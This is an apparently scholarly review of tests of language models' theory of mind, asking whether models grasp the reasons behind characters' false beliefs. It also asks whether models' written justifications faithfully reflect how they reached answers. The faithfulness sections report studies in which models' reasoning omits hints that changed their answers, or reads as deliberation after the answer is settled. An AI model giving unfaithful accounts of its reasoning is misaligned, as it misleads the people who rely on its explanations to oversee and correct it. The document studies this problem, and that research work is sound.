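A researcher can also leave Ines's story as it is and ask the model to explain its prediction. As with children, the researcher has to ask why she thinks the sledge is in the shed, not just why she will look there. De Haan and colleagues marked models' reasoning as well as their answers, but used only one story of each kind. The "why" questions in larger tests are usually about something other than the origin of a false belief.

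### Why did she say that?

Several of these tests use the Strange Stories, in which a character says something that isn't literally true. The reader answers "Was it true, what X said?" and then "Why did X say that?" *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) gave 24 of these stories to students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The research assistants who marked the explanations didn't know that a model had written some of them. GPT-3 scored 83% and the students 86%, which is not a significant difference.

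GPT-3 did less well at predicting false beliefs, scoring 74% on the passages about John's book, compared with 83% for people. So it matched people on one test of explanation but not on this test of prediction. However, the two tests cover different things. Someone who is being sarcastic or telling a white lie isn't mistaken, so a good explanation gives her motive rather than the origin of a false belief.

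Jones and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and people on a Hemingway story in which a couple break up and the reader has to infer what they think and feel. On eight questions about the characters' states of mind, GPT-3 scored 62% and people averaged 46%. People who matched GPT-3's perfect score on reading comprehension averaged 57%, so much of its advantage may have come from following the story better. These questions, too, were mainly about feelings rather than how anyone came to be wrong.

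Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave strange stories to three later models, all now old. GPT-4 did better than people, GPT-3.5 did about as well, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B did worse. The order was different on stories about faux pas. In one, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The scored question was "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" GPT-4 scored below people and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right, while LLaMA2-70B had a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

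The right answer to this question was "no" in every story, so a model that tends to answer that people don't know things would do very well. Strachan and colleagues suspect that this explains LLaMA2-70B's success. The GPT models hardly ever answered that the speaker knew. They usually lost marks by answering that the story didn't make it clear, which is defensible. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. But the question is only about what Lisa knew, not what she wrongly believed about the curtains or why.

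In the misattribution stories of *CogToM*, Tong and colleagues come closer to asking why someone holds a false belief. In one, whisky spills on David's forehead during a bumpy take-off. A flight attendant sees him wiping it with a handkerchief and asks if he would like the air conditioning on. The model must choose one of four reasons for the attendant's question. The correct option gives both the false belief and its origin: the attendant saw David wiping his forehead and thought David was hot.

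A model can pick this option without working out where the belief came from, though, because it is the only one that mentions heat. In the others, the attendant knew about the whisky and wanted to help clean it up, was checking whether David needed a drink, or was reminding him to fasten his seat belt. A better wrong option would be that the attendant thought David was hot because other passengers had complained about the heat, which is the same belief with the wrong origin.

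The misattribution questions have other problems. GPT-5.1 generated most of them and was also one of the models tested. Two people checked each question and agreed on the answer only 73% of the time. Another reviewer found faults in 24% of the questions, which the team revised or dropped. Tong and colleagues show the models' scores on this task only in a chart. The model has to reply with a single letter, so it can't give its own explanation.

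Another *CogToM* task does ask why someone holds a false belief. The Blue Army wants to know whether the Red Army's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. A prisoner truthfully says they are by the sea, but the Blue Army searches the mountains. The correct explanation is that the Blue Army expected him to lie, so it wrongly believed the tanks were in the mountains. The people who checked these questions agreed on every answer. However, the double bluff is a standard plot from the Strange Stories, so a model may already know the explanation.

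In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoid familiar stories by having language models play games. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to the employee's earlier choices, so a good player has to consider how each choice will affect what the employer does next. The researchers assessed players by their payoffs and by which mathematical model of learning best fitted their choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and the learning model that best fitted both included anticipating how the player's choices would affect the employer's.

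In a sense, this game tests whether a player understands where an opponent's expectations come from, though the scores don't depend on explaining this. Sohail and colleagues also found that stating a belief about an opponent can help even when the belief is wrong. When they had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance.

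### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that a researcher asks a model where Ines thinks her sledge is. In a separate conversation, the researcher tells it the correct answer and asks why she thinks so. This way, a model that predicted wrongly doesn't have to explain a belief that Ines doesn't hold. Each story then has one of four outcomes, and both accounts can explain all of them:

| Prediction | Explanation | Reasons-based account | Tracking account |
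|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model found her reasons and predicted from them | A rule gave the prediction, and the model worked out the explanation separately |
| Right | Wrong | The model used her reasons but couldn't state them, or it guessed | A rule gave the prediction, and the model can't explain it |
| Wrong | Right | The model can find her reasons but didn't look for them when predicting | The model has no rule for this case but knows how people explain such beliefs |
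| Wrong | Wrong | The model didn't find her reasons | The model has neither a rule nor an explanation for this case |

The mixed outcomes are the most informative if they happen often. If a model kept predicting correctly but explaining wrongly, it would be hard to argue that its predictions came from Ines's reasons. Children may understand a reason without being able to put it into words, but that is less plausible for a fluent language model. If a model kept explaining correctly but predicting wrongly, that would suggest it can find reasons but often doesn't use them. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted what Mary would do with the mouldy crisps far better after a reminder that she didn't know about the mould. If both answers are wrong, the model may have lost track of the story.

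Counting these outcomes requires both results for each story, not just two averages. If 80% of a model's predictions and 75% of its explanations are right, it could have got both right in anything from 55% to 75% of the stories. Jones and colleagues' results can't provide the count because the researchers told GPT-3 the correct answer to the first question before asking why a character had said something, and left out people's explanations if their first answer was wrong.

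Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, gave a point for a strange story only if both answers were right. ChatGPT-4 scored 13 out of 13, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 11, and adults without autism averaged 11.5. ChatGPT-3.5 got one answer right and one wrong in each story it failed. In one, a woman says that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. ChatGPT-3.5 identified this as an attempt to persuade someone but didn't answer whether her claim was true. In the other, a known liar tells his brother where he has hidden a racket. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that this was untrue, but that the brother might look there anyway. These results only resemble the mixed outcomes in the table, because the first question was about whether a remark was true, not what someone believed.

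Even if a model gets both answers right, it may have worked out the explanation only after making the prediction. For example, a model could use the last-seen rule to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard. When asked why, it could go back to the story, find that he put the chocolate there and was out when his mother moved it, and write a perfect explanation. It could have explained the answer equally well if someone else had supplied it. Asking for the explanation first doesn't solve this, because a model can write down good reasons and still choose its answer in another way. (Whether written reasons reveal what produced an answer is a question for other experiments.)

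A good explanation still shows that the model can find reasons in a story. But this is compatible with a tracking account, in which explaining a mistake is an additional skill.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) raise a similar problem about predictions in *Mind Your Theory*. They argue that a correct answer is evidence that a model considered someone's mental states only if it couldn't have found the answer without doing so. Even then, it may have relied on an accidental pattern. They also think most tests make it obvious when a model needs to consider beliefs. GPT-4o could nearly always tell how many layers of belief a question involved, as in "she thinks that he thinks". A question about why someone is mistaken also reveals that she is mistaken. A better test would make the person wrong in every version of a story and vary what she wrongly believes.

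### The cello in the practice room

The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment. It uses this story:

> A music school has one cello. At noon on Wednesday, Vera and Omar see it in the hall. They go out separately for lunch, and a pupil takes the cello to a repair shop. On her way back, Vera reads a notice outside the practice room: "Loudspeakers locked away until Thursday, when a class will listen to cello recordings here." Through the closed door, she hears a cello. The music is actually a recording, because the class is meeting a day early. Omar comes in by another entrance, where he can't hear the music. The receptionist, who is thinking of yesterday, tells him that the cello is in the practice room. Vera and Omar haven't spoken since noon.

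Vera and Omar now both think the cello is in the practice room, for different reasons. The researcher asks the model where each of them thinks it is and, in separate conversations, why they think so.

The first change sets the story on a Thursday, with the class meeting as planned. Vera reads the same notice and hears the same music, but now she has good reason to think the music is a recording. She should therefore think the cello is still in the hall, where she last saw it. Omar hasn't seen the notice, so he should still believe the receptionist.

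The next two versions go back to Wednesday, and each removes one of the grounds. In the first, Vera and Omar both learn that the receptionist was thinking of yesterday, and the researcher asks who changes their mind. Only Omar should, because Vera never relied on the receptionist. In the second, they both learn that the music was a recording, and only Vera should change her mind. The calculation is the same as for the insurance assessors who blamed the kitchen for different reasons. With both versions, a model can't succeed just by assuming that people give up what they were told more easily than what they worked out.

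In the last version, the receptionist concludes that the cello is in the practice room because she has heard the music herself, not because she is thinking of yesterday. When Vera and Omar learn that the music was a recording and that the receptionist was relying on it, both should change their minds.

A tracker could use the last-seen rule, or a latest-sign rule, which says that people think a thing is wherever they last saw or heard it, or last heard that it was. A more sophisticated tracker could also label each belief with its source and, if that source turned out to be wrong, go back to the place where the person last saw the thing. The table gives the predictions for Vera first and then Omar, and "practice" means the practice room.

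| Version | Last-seen rule | Latest-sign rule | Latest sign with labels | Reasoning from their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Hall, hall | Practice, practice | Practice, practice | Practice, practice |
| Thursday | Hall, hall | Practice, practice | Practice, practice | Hall, practice |
| Receptionist meant yesterday | Hall, hall | Practice, practice | Practice, hall | Practice, hall |
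| Music was a recording | Hall, hall | Practice, practice | Hall, practice | Hall, practice |
| Music was a recording, and the receptionist relied on it | Hall, hall | Practice, practice | Hall, practice | Hall, hall |

The tracker with labels gets eight of the ten answers right, so an average score would make it look nearly as good as a predictor that reasons from evidence. The researcher should give credit for a story only if the model gets all five versions right. The cello is at the repair shop in every version, so a model can't succeed by giving its actual location. The word "thinks" doesn't help either, because Vera and Omar are always wrong.

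A defender of tracking could again add a rule, this time about music on days when a class is listening to recordings. So the researcher would need many stories in which the strength of the evidence changes for different reasons. In one, someone might hear a fire alarm after reading a notice that the alarm will be tested on Friday. A single rule covering all these stories would be hard to distinguish from a grasp of evidence.

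The explanations need a strict marking rule. As in the sledge stories, "she didn't see" isn't enough. A good explanation of Vera's belief on Wednesday has to mention the music. For Thursday, it should say that she last saw the cello in the hall and thinks the music is a recording.

The researcher can also compare each explanation with the model's predictions. If the model's explanation is that Vera holds her belief because of the music, it should predict that she will change her mind on learning that the music was a recording, but not on learning about the receptionist's mistake. Explanations and predictions should usually match on a reasons-based account, because the same reasons produce both. A tracker can give the right explanation and still make predictions that don't fit it. Matching answers would be better evidence than a good explanation alone, though a model could still have learned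 to explain and to predict separately.

The last step is to test the model on an origin of false belief that it hasn't seen in the examples. The researcher first shows the model some stories with correct predictions and explanations. One set covers missed events, testimony and planted evidence, but not inferences like Vera's from signs that nobody planted. Another set of the same size includes such inferences. The researcher compares how well the model predicts Vera's belief after each set, then repeats the test with a different origin left out.

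If the model works from reasons, leaving out the examples of inference should make little difference, since the examples of testimony and planted evidence also show people believing what their evidence supports. If it uses a separate rule for each origin of belief, it should do worse without them. It might apply the last-seen rule instead and say that Vera thinks the cello is in the hall. It should also have trouble explaining her belief even after the researcher tells it what she thinks, unless it has learned to explain such beliefs separately.

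The researcher should give the same stories to people. Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on false belief stories with small changes like those that had made GPT models fail, and people also failed on half of the changes. If people overlook what the notice implies on Thursday, a model that makes the same mistake may be predicting as people do. Asking the model what day it is and what the notice says would also help to check that it has followed the story.

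A large drop on the omitted origin would be good evidence that the model relies on separate rules. No drop would be weaker evidence that it works from reasons, because its original training probably included many stories about misleading sounds. To rule this out, the researcher could train a small model from scratch on text without such stories, though a small model might fail because it can't follow the plot.

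## Whether a model's written justification reveals how it made the prediction

Even if a language model correctly explains why Vera thinks the cello is in the practice room, it may have predicted her belief in another way. A justification is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. If a model uses the last-seen rule and then writes a good account of Maxi's evidence, its justification is plausible but not faithful. A faithful justification can also be bad. De Haan and colleagues report that Claude wrote that Adu would look for his flower on the chest because he "doesn't know it was moved". This is a poor reason, since the flower is in plain sight, but it fits the wrong answer well and may have produced it.

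It also matters whether the model writes its justification before or after its answer. A model produces text in order, so a justification written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. At best, it accurately reports how the model reached the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model uses the text so far to produce what comes next, but it doesn't have to.

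A later justification may reveal little about how a model made its prediction. Asked about the box that Jake himself had mislabelled, Claude claimed in its first answer that the label would override his memory. When de Haan and colleagues asked "Why?", it argued for the opposite answer, so this justification can't be a report of how it reached the first answer.

Researchers can't read the full reasoning of some commercial models. De Haan and colleagues received only summaries from Claude and GPT-5, and GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning.

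### Changing what the model reads

A common test of faithfulness adds a cue to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions relying on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions whose answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

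In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful justification should mention it. The measure is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches for which the reasoning admits using the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

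According to Young, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain why the models left out the hint.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rates also depended on the kind of hint. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because these rates vary so much, we can't use them to estimate how often a model's explanation of a false belief is faithful.

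A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress this in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model that mentions a hint from one that admits the hint changed its answer. Judging whether a text admits this is hard, and Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

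*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose that 30 answers change when researchers add a hint, but six of them would have changed on a second run anyway. A model that reported every hint it used would mention the hint in only 24 of the 30 cases, and score 80%. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make models' answers vary as little as possible.

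Researchers can also test a justification by changing whatever the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies (*Position*, 2026). If a model writes that Maxi will look in the red cupboard because he didn't see the move to the green one, the researcher rewrites the story so that he did see it. A model that still answers "red" probably wasn't relying on what Maxi saw. If it now answers "green", the justification has passed one test, but the model may have responded to something else in the rewritten story.

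Some evidence suggests that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with or without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best-performing models. The explanations are therefore unlikely to be pure invention, though most of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

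### Changing what the model writes

When a model reasons before answering, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four ways Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023. They removed the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. According to Young, they found that the reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

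In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) investigated where this variation comes from. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced one step of its reasoning with a mistake, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model.

| Questions | Correct before any change | Followed the mistake to a wrong answer |
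|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had a different kind of mistake from the others, so Jia and Mu also compared the effect of wrong numbers in easy and hard arithmetic. Wrong numbers misled the model 3.9% of the time in school mathematics and 64.5% of the time in the harder problems. The written reasoning seems to matter most when the model can't easily find the answer without it.

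Jia and Mu point out that this test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. A model can also ignore an inserted mistake for a good reason. If someone adds "Maxi watched his mother move the chocolate" to the reasoning about Maxi's story, a careful model should check the story and still answer "red".

Simple false belief stories are easy for recent models, so their written reasoning should make little difference, and some results support this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that cutting off long reasoning had a negligible effect on the simpler questions in ToMBench, a theory of mind test. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small models by rewarding correct answers on stories about moved objects. One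 model's responses became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a test with up to four layers of belief, rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. Models trained only on the correct answers, with no written reasoning, did about as well or better. These models didn't need to write down the characters' reasons, though they may still have worked them out internally.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, explain why this may be possible. On Hi-ToM questions with three or four layers of belief, one can get 99% right by naming the place where the object was when the outermost person left. If the question is what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, this means applying the last-seen rule to Nathan alone. A model trained on data with such shortcuts answered a question of this kind by writing about what Jack had seen and then attributing the conclusion to everyone. Zhong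 and colleagues report that models trained this way scored over 93% on questions like those in their training but failed to give logically sound reasoning 90% of the time.

Written reasoning was more useful on tests without obvious shortcuts. On OpenToM, a model that Zhong and colleagues trained to reason before answering scored 89.1%, compared with 78.7% for one trained to answer directly. When they gave the original, untrained model the trained model's reasoning with the final answers removed, its score rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The reasoning therefore contained much of what was needed to answer the questions, but the trained model might not have relied on it the way the untrained model did. In about 15% of the trained model's errors, its reasoning was correct but it chose the wrong option.

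Zhong and colleagues also had two other models rate the reasoning for "faithfulness", and it scored 9.4 out of 10 on OpenToM. But the raters could judge only whether the reasoning fit the story and the answer. Finding out whether the reasoning produced the answer would require an experiment on the model.

### Comparing the text with the computation

In the most direct test, *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer. They applied it at many points in the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. At each point, they also had another model try to identify, from the text alone, which answer the reasoning had reached.

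On general knowledge questions, the probe could identify the final answer long before it appeared in the text, but the lag was shorter on graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the general knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

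Reasoning is "performative" when the model seems to be deliberating but is already confident of its answer. Such text misleads readers about when the model settled on its answer, but it may still give the reasons that led the model there. Similarly, a doctor who recognises measles at a glance can truthfully cite the rash as her reason, even if she then works through a checklist for her students.

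Checking a model's stated reasons requires knowing how it computed its answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues worked out much of this computation for a set of simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B, an older model with 80 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word in the text and can copy information from earlier words to later ones.

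The model starts by marking each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. By layers 33 to 38, it has attached the markers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies the same two markers to the end of the question and searches the story for a drink that has them. This search first retrieves a marker meaning "the second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee" from the story.

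Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by running the model on two stories and transplanting numbers from one run into the other. In the story the numbers came from, the right answer was "tea", the first drink. In the story that received them, the first drink was "beer" and the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. When they transplanted the numbers after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the numbers already contained the word. When they transplanted them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the receiving story, so at this stage the numbers must have contained the ticket.

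In other stories, a sentence establishes whether Bob can see what Carla does. The right answer is "coffee" if he can and "unknown" if he can't, since he then doesn't know what is in her cup. The model forms another marker for this relation at that sentence, where it remains until about layer 23. The model keeps one copy there and passes another to the words of the question. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses the question's copy to retrieve further information from the sentence. After layer 31, transplanting the numbers for the question and answer alone can change "unknown" to "coffee".

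Prakash and colleagues think the model fetches the marker for Carla. It could then work out what Bob believes by looking up what Carla did. But they acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what it fetches from stories with only two characters.

### Evidence or only access?

The marker for whether Bob can see Carla represents his access. These experiments don't require the model to represent his evidence as well, because whatever Bob sees is true and gives him no reason for doubt. The model can find the right drink using only whether Bob can see Carla.

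The mechanism also resembles registration, but it connects a character with a container and its contents instead of with an object and its place. The characters in these stories also never end up with a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, a separate set of theory of mind stories, but they based their step-by-step account on the simpler stories. That account covers only correct answers, because they excluded stories the model got wrong.

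The cello story suggests a way to look for a representation of evidence, because Vera reads and hears the same things on Wednesday and Thursday but should draw different conclusions. Researchers could transplant some of the model's activations from the Thursday run into the Wednesday run and look for a place where this changes the model's answer about Vera from "practice room" to "hall". They would have to rule out that the activations encoded only the day of the week, which they could do by trying the same transplant in the story about a fire alarm test, where the day plays a different part. If the transplant also made the model treat a person's evidence as weaker there, the model would have a representation of how well evidence supports a belief, separate from what the person saw or heard.

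Prakash and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that simple probes could read different characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity. Altering this activity substantially changed the model's performance on theory of mind tasks, so the model was probably using what the probes had found. But the probes may have found something other than beliefs. In ordinary false belief stories, "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the red cupboard" goes together with "Maxi was outside during the move" and "the chocolate started in the red cupboard". A probe could detect either of these facts and seem to detect the belief.

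Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow an inserted mistake, and the probes were right 99.9% of the time. But the labels they had given the examples partly depended on the kind of mistake. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Altering the model's activity in the direction the probe had identified didn't change how the model dealt with the mistakes. Altering it in eight directions together did, in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the mistake.

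A model could represent a character's evidence even if a simple probe fails to detect it. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, the simplest kind of probe could hardly detect the model's answer, but one that combined information from many words detected it easily.

### Testing "because she did not see the move"

Suppose a model predicts that Ines thinks her sledge is by the back door, and writes, "She thinks so because she did not see her father move it to the cellar." This sentence explains Ines's belief, and it can be true however the model made its prediction. It is faithful to that process only if the model used the fact that she didn't see the move.

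To test this, researchers would have to change what Ines sees separately from what usually goes with it. In the following versions of the story, the model might rely on what she saw, on whether she was at home, or only on the familiar plot.

| While her father moves the sledge, Ines is | What she saw | Whether she was at home | Familiar plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At school | Back door | Back door | Back door |
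| At home, watching him | Cellar | Cellar | Back door |
| At home, asleep | Back door | Cellar | Back door |
| At school, watching him on her phone | Cellar | Back door | Back door |

If the model gets all four versions right and its justification mentions each time what Ines did or didn't see, then what she saw was probably a real cause of its predictions. A model that relies on whether she was at home would get the last two wrong. It might still write "because she did not see the move" about the version in which she is at school, which would be true and convincing.

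A justification can also name one cause and leave out another. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models were more likely to treat John as mistaken when the text to complete began with "John thinks". Researchers could easily turn this into a test like Chen's by collecting the stories in which this wording changes a model's answer, asking for a justification, and counting how often it mentions the wording. A justification that mentions only what John saw would be incomplete, even if what he saw also affected the answer.

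For an even stronger test, researchers could find the model's internal marker for whether Ines saw the move and replace it with the opposite one, leaving the story unchanged. The model should then predict that she thinks the sledge is in the cellar. If it also writes that she saw her father move it, the same information is affecting both the prediction and the justification. If it predicts the cellar but still writes that she didn't see the move, the prediction and justification come from different parts of the computation.

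Existing studies cover parts of such a test, but the three described here do not establish whether "because she did not see the move" is a faithful justification. Zhong and colleagues rewrote stories so that the right answer changed, for example by turning "like" into "dislike". The accuracy of their model that reasons before answering fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while that of a model trained only on answers fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. These scores measure whether the answers changed correctly, not whether the written reasons changed with them. Prakash and colleagues altered what the model represented about seeing, but they studied one-word answers, not justifications. De Haan and colleagues marked the models' reasoning as an explanation but did not test whether it had produced the answer.

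### People's explanations of their own judgments

People also misreport why they judge as they do. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper describes shoppers who preferred garments on the right and denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to what caused a judgment, so they infer a plausible cause, and an onlooker doing the same tends to give the same answer.

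One way to check a language model's justification is to give another model only the story and the prediction, and ask it to justify the prediction. If it writes the same justification, the original may come from general knowledge of how people explain beliefs. The original could still be true. For example, someone may predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard, and only afterwards infer that she based her prediction on what Maxi saw. She will often be right, because what Maxi saw is both a good reason for the prediction and a likely cause of it.

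In Nisbett and Wilson's garment experiment and Chen's hint experiments, the real cause of the judgment was not a good reason for it. A pair of stockings being on the right, for example, does not justify choosing it. People and models may well explain their judgments more accurately when the cause is also a good reason, so these experiments could make their explanations of false beliefs seem less trustworthy than they are. But a model that predicts false beliefs by recognising a familiar plot is in much the same position as the shoppers, because it can easily cite a better reason than the one that produced its prediction.

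Unfaithful justifications are not enough to show that a model lacks an understanding of reasons, unless we would conclude the same about people, who also give them. This comparison doesn't excuse a model's unfaithful justifications.

### Competence without a report

A defender of language models could go further and argue that the faithfulness of a justification doesn't matter. When we ask a model why Ines is mistaken, we usually want to know about Ines, not how the model made its prediction. A chess player may see a good move at once and work out afterwards why it is good. Her explanation doesn't describe how she found the move, but it is still evidence that she understands the position.

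The chess player's explanation is convincing because she can also say which reply would have refuted the move, and she would play differently if one pawn stood elsewhere. A model that explains a character's false belief by writing "she did not see the move" gives much weaker evidence of competence, because it may only have learned the phrase. Better evidence would be that it rejects this explanation in stories where the phrase is true but doesn't explain the belief.

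With that evidence, the reply is a good answer to the claim that the model has no grasp of reasons at all. Unlike the person Butterfill imagined, who can't say why anyone should hold a belief, such a model can assess the grounds for one, however it makes its predictions. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the model *predicts* by finding reasons. It also doesn't help anyone use the model's explanations to foresee its mistakes, because the explanations would have to be connected to the predictions.

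A justification that had nothing to do with a model's first prediction may still influence later ones, because it becomes part of the text from which the model makes them. For example, reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew improved its prediction of what she would do. Researchers could test this by asking a model to explain why Ines thinks her sledge is in the garage and, in some runs, replacing its explanation with one that cites the wrong source. They would then ask what Ines will think when she learns that her grandmother wasn't wearing her glasses. If the replacement changes the model's answer, the model is using the written reasons to predict her belief, wherever they came from.
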